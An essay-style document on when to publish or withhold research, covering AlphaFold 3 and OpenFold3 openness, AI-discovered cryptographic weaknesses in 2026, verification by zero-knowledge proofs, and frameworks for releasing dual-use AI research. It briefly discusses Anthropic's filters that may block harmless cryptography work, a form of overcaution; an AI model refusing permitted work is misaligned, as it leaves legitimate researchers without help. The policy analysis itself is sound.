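AlphaFold 3 is now partly open. Google DeepMind's repository offers the prediction code under a licence that permits commercial use, but access to the weights remains at the company's "sole discretion". *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports that the terms for the weights had not changed since November 2024. It also reports that AlphaFold 3 can rank a different prediction first when run on a different kind of computer chip, even with the same seed. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this through a website that runs only on Google's machines.

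The most open model of this type is OpenFold3, which AlQuraishi's group and the OpenFold Consortium of universities and companies built to reproduce AlphaFold 3 as exactly as possible. They released a preview in October 2025, and in March 2026 the consortium released the training data alongside the weights and the code for training and testing. It reports results competitive with AlphaFold 3 for most kinds of molecule, though antibodies remain a weakness. Anyone with enough computing power can now repeat the whole training and testing process, which AlphaFold 3's makers have never made possible for their model.

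Drug companies want open code but not open data. Only about 2% of the protein structures in public databases include the kind of molecule that interests them, and they have many more such structures in their own files. In 2025, five of them agreed to train OpenFold3 jointly on their private structures without sharing the structures with one another, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Outsiders will be able to check the public version of the model, but probably not the improved version trained on the private structures.

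Isomorphic has gone further and stopped sharing its methods. On 10 February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, which AlQuraishi called an advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4", and it has no plans to reveal how the system works. Isomorphic described IsoDDE in its own 27-page report, so no journal's code rule applied. According to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the company reports that IsoDDE predicts binding strength better than both Boltz-2 and slower physics-based methods.

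The later IsoDDE report lends some support to *Nature*'s editorial. The AlphaFold 3 paper lacked code, but it contained enough detail for other teams to build models nearly as good within months. The IsoDDE report contains so little detail that other teams cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from a better method and how much from private data. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential and expects open models to catch up using public structures.

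## Cryptography in 2026: publishing one attack and restricting others

Isomorphic kept IsoDDE's methods secret to protect its business. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld research to avoid helping attackers, because their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic had published an attack on another scheme in July.

### Why cryptographers publish attacks

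Many cryptographic schemes depend on a mathematical problem that is easy to set but seems very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, but no publicly known method can recover them from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that this problem, or any other that such schemes use, is hard. The evidence is that many capable people have tried to solve it and failed, which is only good evidence if people who succeed say so.

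Cryptographers therefore treat a published attack as a contribution. It shows designers when to abandon a scheme or use longer keys, ideally before anyone depends on the scheme. For years, the US standards agency NIST has invited attacks on candidates for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Researchers broke one earlier candidate in about an hour on a laptop, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026).

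HAWK was another candidate. It produced digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Experts had examined it for two years when, on 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halved its key strength. This is worse than it sounds. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64 makes an attack

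2^128 ÷ 2^64 = 2^64 ≈ 18 billion billion

times cheaper. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The people involved mostly managed the project and checked computations.

Publishing the attack on HAWK was an easy decision because nobody was using the scheme to protect anything. The timing was also good, because the internet is now moving from old schemes to new ones, as the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out (quoted in Willison, 2026). If AI is going to become good at breaking schemes, it is better for that to happen while people are still choosing which ones to use.

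### Telling the people who must fix it

When security researchers find a flaw in something people already use, they normally practise coordinated disclosure. For example, someone who finds a way past a phone's lock screen tells the manufacturer privately, and the two agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away. The manufacturer sends out an update, and then the researcher publishes the work so that others can check it and learn from it.

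This is much harder when the flaw is in mathematics that everyone uses, because no single manufacturer can fix it. Thousands of companies, governments and volunteer programmers would have to replace the scheme, and a flaw disclosed to all of them would not stay secret for long. Replacement is also slow, because both ends of a connection must support the new scheme before either can drop the old one. An attacker who recorded encrypted messages before the switch can still read them afterward.

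A warning can reveal too much about a secret finding. In December, the US government told organisations to change their cryptography. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the schemes its guidance singled out that the secret finding might be an attack on widely used elliptic curves, a kind of mathematics behind much of today's web encryption.

Coordinated disclosure can work for mathematics when the danger is remote. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind leading post-quantum schemes. Knodel (2026) reports in *How to Respond Not if but When* that Anthropic had first shared the findings privately, and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Outside cryptographers judged the papers interesting but no threat to any cryptography in use.

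### The December findings

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice that day, quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat". Both statements could be true if the danger is a few years off, but the agencies did not explain the difference.

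Three days later the companies issued a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) posted on its website. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies did not name any affected scheme, but said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

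| Finding | Is the cryptography in use? | What the public received | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | No | A report on the attack | Yes |
| Lattice papers, November | Yes, but in no practical danger | The papers, after private notice | Yes |
| Undisclosed weaknesses, December | Yes | A statement that they exist | No |

The companies withheld most of their conclusions as well as their methods, so they went further than the advisers who wanted to cut the methods from the bird flu papers. A bank needs to know which of its systems to replace first, even if it doesn't need to know how an attack works. The companies advised following the NSA's steps and moving to post-quantum schemes, and they expected to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

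Without details, people passed on rumours. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several. The head of Cloudflare, a large internet company, advised people to assume that both main web encryption schemes were affected, while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian, a security expert, worries that panic will lead organisations to rush the change and break important systems.

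The joint statement did not mention a pause in research. But according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the *New York Times* had reported that the NSA asked both companies to stop their cryptography work and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said that both companies and Google had paused. The NSA was also considering security clearances for such research and a "first look" at important findings. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that all three had stopped.

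On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down and said it was helping the companies guard against foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

### Should the research itself slow down?

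Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks people are confusing how to disclose discoveries with whether to keep searching for them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, especially when engineers need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems, but opposes slowing the search. It argues that cryptography is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical idea will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop looking, their adversaries may find the same weaknesses first. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

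Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement. Withholding their methods is consistent with it, at least for a while. But cryptographers build on one another's results, so keeping methods secret for years slows research.

The case for restriction starts from the fact that others can obtain an attack even if nobody publishes it. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the laboratories' work. Goldwasser's distinction does not address this fear, because spies could steal an attack from the laboratory that found it, however careful the laboratory is about disclosure. Customers might also use a company's models to find the same weakness. Replacing cryptography takes years, so even a modest delay could leave fewer systems exposed when attackers catch up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said encryption was a special case because the government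 has such a strong interest in it, and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

How much a pause achieves depends on how far ahead the American companies are. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind, and that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. If those estimates are right, a pause provides about three months at most. Even Anthropic and OpenAI may need longer than that to move their own systems. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Fear of theft is a better reason to guard the laboratories more closely than to stop their work.

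The NSA would also have a conflict of interest as a reviewer. Its code-breakers could use a newly discovered weakness against foreign targets until others learned of it, so seeing every finding first would give the agency a reason to delay warnings that everyone else needs. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government instead.

Restrictions already affect ordinary researchers. Grubbs (2026) reports in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that Anthropic now forbids customers to use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Anthropic expects this to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. But very few sessions involve cryptography research, so the figure is a poor measure of how much of that research the rule will stop. Anthropic concedes that its filters may block some harmless work, including the design of new cryptographic schemes.

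Grubbs, a cryptographer, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks the filters will hinder the people who must replace the weak schemes. He argues that big companies will probably negotiate exceptions, while small companies and independent researchers won't. It is unclear whether a customer could still use Claude for an attack like the one on HAWK. HAWK was not widely used, but Anthropic's safeguards also cover attacks on post-quantum replacements for today's standards.

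### How to check a result that stays secret

Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) separates the companies' claims that readers can check from those they have to take on trust. The second group includes the important claims, such as how serious the weaknesses are. The botulinum toxin that turned out to be treatable is a reason to want a way to check such claims.

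One option is to show the result to reviewers whom both sides trust, much as third parties rerun analyses of confidential records inside secure data centres. A suitable group is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026), advises researchers on how to disclose an advance and warn the people it affects. It published the assessment of Anthropic's lattice papers, but those were public. With a secret result, readers would have only the reviewers' verdict, and each extra reviewer could leak the method. Soghoian understands that the people who know about the December findings have had to promise secrecy, and wants cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk.

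A company can also prove a claim by solving a challenge. Suppose it says it can find the prime factors of very large numbers. A sceptic picks two large primes, multiplies them and sends the company only the product. If the company returns the two primes, the sceptic can check them with one multiplication and learns nothing about the method. The HAWK attack was nearly as easy to test. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on Green's blog, explains that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can confirm that it recovers keys.

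But many important attacks are too expensive to run. Imagine one that cuts the work of breaking a scheme from 2^128 steps to 2^110. That is 262,144 times less work, and cryptographers would take it very seriously. Yet a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need

2^110 ÷ 10^18 ≈ 1.3 × 10^15 seconds

or about 41 million years. The company could demonstrate the attack on a smaller version of the scheme, but the sceptic would have to trust that the saving carries over to the full one. A proof that a computer can check would help, though Green warns that experts still have to make sure the theorem says what its authors think it says.

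A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing the secret behind it. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben is colour-blind and doubts that they differ at all. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right n times in a row would be

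(1/2)^n

which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds. By then Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

In March 2026 Google estimated what a quantum computer would need to break one form of elliptic-curve cryptography. It kept its algorithm secret because it feared misuse, and supported the estimate with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google claimed the algorithm needed only 1,175 logical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer after error correction. Experts had thought it would take at least 20 times as many. The largest machine in July had just under 100 logical qubits.

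The first version of Google's proof had a flaw comparable to a mirror that let Anna see Ben's hands and pass his test with two red balls. A team led by Keegan Ryan showed that the proof would accept false claims, including one about an algorithm that lacked a kind of operation it would have needed. Google corrected the proof in mid-April. Outsiders could find the error because they could examine the proof, even though they could not see the algorithm. The algorithm itself stayed secret for only a few days.

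Anthropic is developing such proofs for another purpose. Its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a company prove which of its models produced a given answer. This could help outsiders confirm that they are testing the model described in a published report.

Anthropic and OpenAI offered no proof of this kind for the December findings, and one may not be possible. A zero-knowledge proof needs a precise claim that a computer can verify, but cryptographers often estimate the computing resources an attack needs from assumptions they cannot prove. The claim would also have to name the scheme, which the companies have so far avoided doing. Even a perfect proof would show only that the attack exists, so other cryptographers could not use it to improve the attack or to design a scheme that resists it.

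## Arguments over releasing AI research that could be misused

AI researchers have argued about withholding dangerous results since 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2, and general principles have settled little. The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement on responsible AI, advises people to "restrict open access and public dissemination" when misuse is likely and would endanger the public, but also states that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) points out that these two principles conflict. Choosing between them in a particular case requires predicting who would use the result and what for.

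### What attackers and defenders gain

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether publishing a result would increase or reduce deliberate harm. It leaves aside the ordinary benefits of science, such as economic growth.

Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered the result themselves or learned it from other attackers, or to people who can't use it. An attacker has to notice and understand the paper, and may still lack money, equipment or practical skill. Research on defence can help attackers too, since someone who knows how a detector works can try to evade it.

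The people who gain most from a published result are good enough to apply it but not good enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Its limits depend on how hard the result is to discover and to apply. If only a handful of scientists could have made the discovery, nearly everyone able to apply it gains from the paper. If the paper includes a ready-made hacking program, people who can barely program gain as well.

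Defenders, too, may already know what a paper reveals or be unable to use it. Even if they learn something new, the knowledge protects people only if enough defenders work on a defence, an effective one exists, and they can get it to everyone at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a centrifuge design for enriching uranium in the 1960s, which would have helped a country build a bomb without helping a neighbour build a better bunker.

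Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to ignore this argument and ask what rule they would like the whole field to follow, because if every group expects the others to publish, all of them will. This is good advice for a field that can agree on a rule, but a laboratory that holds back alone may gain only a few months' delay, as OpenAI did.

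### An example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers find a way to break into a banking app. If 1,000 criminals had the method, each would steal $10,000 a year. If the researchers keep quiet, 60% of the criminals get the method anyway and nobody builds a defence, so the thefts come to

1,000 × 60% × $10,000 = $6 million

If the researchers publish, all 1,000 criminals get the method, but the bank sends out a fix that stops 70% of the thefts. That leaves

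1,000 × 30% × $10,000 = $3 million

so publication halves the harm.

Now suppose the method clones voices, and the criminals use it to phone people and pose as their relatives. Families could agree on a password, but few bother, so the defence stops only 20% of the thefts. With everything else unchanged, publication leads to

1,000 × 80% × $10,000 = $8 million

in thefts, which is $2 million more than secrecy. On these assumptions, publishing helps only if the defence stops more than 40% of the thefts, because 40% of the criminals would otherwise have gone without the method.

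What defenders would have found out for themselves matters just as much. If the bank would have noticed the break-ins and stopped half of them without the paper, thefts would have totaled $3 million either way, so there would have been no benefit from publishing.

In the banking case, the researchers can do better by warning the bank privately and publishing once it has sent out the fix. With voice cloning, they have nobody comparable to warn.

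### Why software flaws are a poor guide

In 2019, people on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure. Richard Socher, whose team at Salesforce released a larger model, had first said that such models were not dangerous. He later accepted that they were, but argued that researchers needed access to them to guard against misuse, as they do in computer security.

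Shevlane and Dafoe think openness works in computer security for reasons that often don't apply to AI. Programmers can usually fix a software flaw completely within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Others are also fairly likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it secret doesn't achieve much.

AI that imitates people exploits habits that are hard to change. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. The Partnership on AI, whose partners include technology companies and universities, similarly argues that fake video exploits a weakness in human eyesight, so it is unclear whom a researcher should notify. One option is to notify researchers who build detectors, but anyone can claim to be such a researcher.

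Detectors also have limits. The developers of Grover, a fake-news model, found that after they removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them. A detector for cloned voices might have to monitor ordinary phone calls, and would wrongly flag some of them.

The same problem arises outside AI. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, although publishing such methods was normal in computer security.

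Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. Their argument is convincing for fake voices and text. It applies less clearly to AI agents that break into computers, because defenders can repair the flaws these agents exploit. But each repair fixes only one flaw, and the agent can look for another. Defenders benefit from a published agent mainly if they run it themselves and fix the flaws it finds before an attacker exploits them.

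Researchers who publish AI agents that carry out attacks rarely explain how to defend against them. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers on such agents. Only 31% contained any advice for defenders, mostly brief and generic, and 7% had advice specific to attacks by AI. Half of the papers came with either the code or the prompts used to direct the attacks. A skilled defender can learn from the code without any advice, so the figures on advice understate the help that defenders got. Still, only eight papers listed preparing defenders as a benefit of the work. Most mentioned the shortage of professional security testers or the hope of making security testing more widely available.

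### What people disagree about

Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most of this dispute comes from different predictions about the effects of releasing research. Some people value openness for its own sake and would oppose any restriction, but others would change their minds if they expected different effects.

People disagree about whether misuse, which could be catastrophic, is a larger risk than restrictions that could leave a few rich laboratories and countries in control of AI. They also disagree about whether withholding research works, since another group may release the same thing, though even a short delay could give defenders time to prepare. A third disagreement is about how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who expects them soon has a reason to build careful habits now, even if today's models are fairly harmless.

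The case for openness is also partly about safety. The Partnership on AI argues that researchers who work in secret are prone to groupthink and lose the outside criticism that would correct their mistakes. Openness also lets other people study how to prevent harm and discuss risks the researchers missed. These are strong objections to keeping a result secret permanently, but weaker objections to a delay of a few months if someone outside the laboratory can check the work in the meantime.

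Companies can use the risk of harm as an excuse for commercial secrecy, as Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018. Whittlestone and Ovadya think established procedures for deciding what to publish would make this excuse harder to use.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Asked what worried them most about AI, 10.6% named malicious use, the most common answer, and 3.9% named the concentration of power. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and researchers who worry about misuse would not necessarily hold back their own papers.

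### Who should decide

*The Ethics of Dangerous Code*, a column by Neuroskeptic in *Discover* magazine, describes a case where researchers themselves decided to withhold their code. Arunima Roy and colleagues had trained neural networks to spot people at risk of suicidal thoughts from their tweets. They cited the code's "sensitive and potentially stigmatizing nature".

Neuroskeptic agrees that people could abuse such a tool but thinks an independent committee should decide whether to release it. Authors who plan to sell their software have a reason to exaggerate its dangers, and enthusiastic authors may overlook real ones. Ethics committees already review experiments on people, but they usually exempt studies that use existing data, such as tweets. The journal's editors were therefore the only people outside the team who had to approve this study.

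A committee would reduce the conflict of interest, but its members would need to understand misuse as well as the treatment of research subjects, and it would need some power to enforce its decisions. The board that advised cutting the methods from the bird flu papers had plenty of expertise but could only make recommendations, and its plan failed.

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. Researchers should report the possible consequences of their work in their papers and discuss them openly with colleagues. Heads of laboratories should look for risks early in a project and commend staff who find them. Journals and conferences should ask reviewers whether a paper discusses its consequences properly, and should set up a separate process, with experts from several fields, for papers that seem dangerous.

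The process is separate from the review of a paper's quality because judging what a paper could lead to takes different expertise. The experts are not supposed to rely only on the risks that the authors mention, because authors would learn to say less about risks if a frank account could get a paper rejected.

Authors should also report how much computing power they used. People checking the work need this to estimate what it would cost to repeat, and risk reviewers need it to estimate who could afford to copy it.

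The Partnership on AI raises several objections to its own advice. Reviewers are already overworked, authors may treat the questions as a formality, and a paper that passes may seem safer than it is. A list of possible misuses could also give criminals ideas. In addition, many AI researchers post their work online without waiting for peer review. A conference panel can do little about a paper that anyone can already download, so reviews inside laboratories matter more.

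In a survey published in 2021, most researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences wanted institutions such as laboratories and universities to assess a paper's possible harms before releasing it. Most also thought authors must always describe their methods, but fewer thought they must always share a trained model.

Computer security conferences now have some of the firmest rules. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 policies of six conferences and found that all reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. USENIX Security, one of the six, requires authors to say how they reduced the risks of their work or which risks remain. Few of the 54 papers on agents that carry out attacks would have met that standard. The authors acknowledged in 57% of the papers that others could misuse their system, but reported a concrete measure to prevent misuse in only 15%. In 91%,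 they described how they had protected their own experiment. Most of the papers predate the rules, so these figures don't measure whether the rules work.

### What each artefact adds

Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*, warn that a measure which serves one ethical aim can set back another. They treat reproducibility as a matter of research integrity and misuse as a separate matter of consequences. Releasing code, for example, can help with the first and make the second worse. How large each effect is depends on the artefact:

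| Artefact | What a checker gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Something to investigate, but no evidence | The idea, and some reason to think it works |
| Method | The reasoning, and a basis for rebuilding the system | A great deal, if skilled enough to apply it but not to invent it |
| Code | A record of what the authors did, and a way to rerun it | Less work, which matters most to the less skilled |
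| Training data | A way to find errors and leaked test questions | A way to train a similar model, given enough computing power |
| Model weights | A way to repeat the tests on the same model | A working system without the cost of training |

The last column partly follows Shevlane and Dafoe. They reason that highly capable attackers can recreate the code from a good description, so releasing the code mainly helps less capable attackers. Releasing weights mainly helps people who cannot afford to train the model, so withholding them makes more difference when the model is expensive to train.

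Publishing a claim without the supporting data, code or methods is a poor choice, because it can alert attackers to an idea while giving other researchers almost nothing to check. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) call the risk of alerting attackers an "attention hazard". The claim may still be worth publishing if defenders need the warning.

Releasing the materials used to test a model usually offers a much better balance of benefit and risk than releasing the model itself. Test questions, the model's answers and the program that scores them let readers recompute the results without giving them the model's abilities. Roy's team could have listed the detector's prediction and the true outcome for each account, without names or tweets. Readers could then have checked the detector's accuracy without being able to use it to scan anyone's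 tweets, though they could not have told whether test cases had leaked into the training data. For an agent that breaks into computers, the answers may be working attacks, so its makers would have to withhold some of them.

Authors can also release part of the code. The Partnership on AI notes that code for training a model on a single processor is much less open to misuse than code that runs on hundreds. Other researchers could use the single-processor code to test the method, but not to confirm results that appear only at full scale.

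Withholding all the code can slow misuse even when the method is public. The researchers who made Face2Face, which changes a person's facial expressions in a video, described their technique but did not release the code. Three years later, according to Ovadya and Whittlestone, nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. They think this was partly because AI engineers were in demand elsewhere, so the technique might have spread faster if they had been easier to hire.

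Model weights are the hardest artefact to release for checking without also enabling misuse, because a checker and an attacker both want to run the model. Authors can release a smaller version, but tests on that version won't confirm what the full model can do. Judging artefacts one at a time can also miss what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "composition problem", in which two pieces of research that are harmless separately can become dangerous when someone combines them.

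### Access short of full release

Authors can't easily make model weights safe by leaving something out, so recent proposals focus more on who gets a model and when. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing the weights of advanced models where developers can manage the risks, along with safeguards, monitoring and spending on society's ability to cope with misuse. Of these measures, monitoring is the difficult one once people have their own copies.

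*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with hardly any restrictions. In its model, withholding weights delays only people who can't get an equivalent elsewhere. A government agency might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a small hospital's security staff might have to wait.

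Commey assumes that each group has a constant rate λ of obtaining a substitute. After t years, the share of the group that still has none, and would therefore gain from a release, is

e^(−λt)

Commey's starting values for the rate of finding a substitute for the withheld model are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39% of those attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute, so secrecy would hold back a larger share of defenders. But it would also hold back nearly all casual attackers, who rarely have another source. Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends largely on how much harm casual attackers could do with the model.

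The rates are assumptions, and Commey finds that each of the four policies is best for some values. The model is therefore more useful for showing what a laboratory should try to estimate before a release than for choosing a policy. Commey also counts rivals' releases as substitutes, which Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to ignore. Commey's approach is right for predicting what a delay would achieve, because an attacker can use a rival's model instead.

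Giving defenders early access works only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success under Commey's assumptions is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is now the attackers' rate. Suppose defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and get a six-month head start. With λ at 0.95, they succeed about 52% of the time. Doubling the head start to a year raises this to 64%, but halving the time they need raises it to 74%. In this example, a laboratory would do better to help defenders work faster than to keep the model back for longer. The real chances may be lower, because the model leaves out leaks by the people given early access and protections that turn out not to work.
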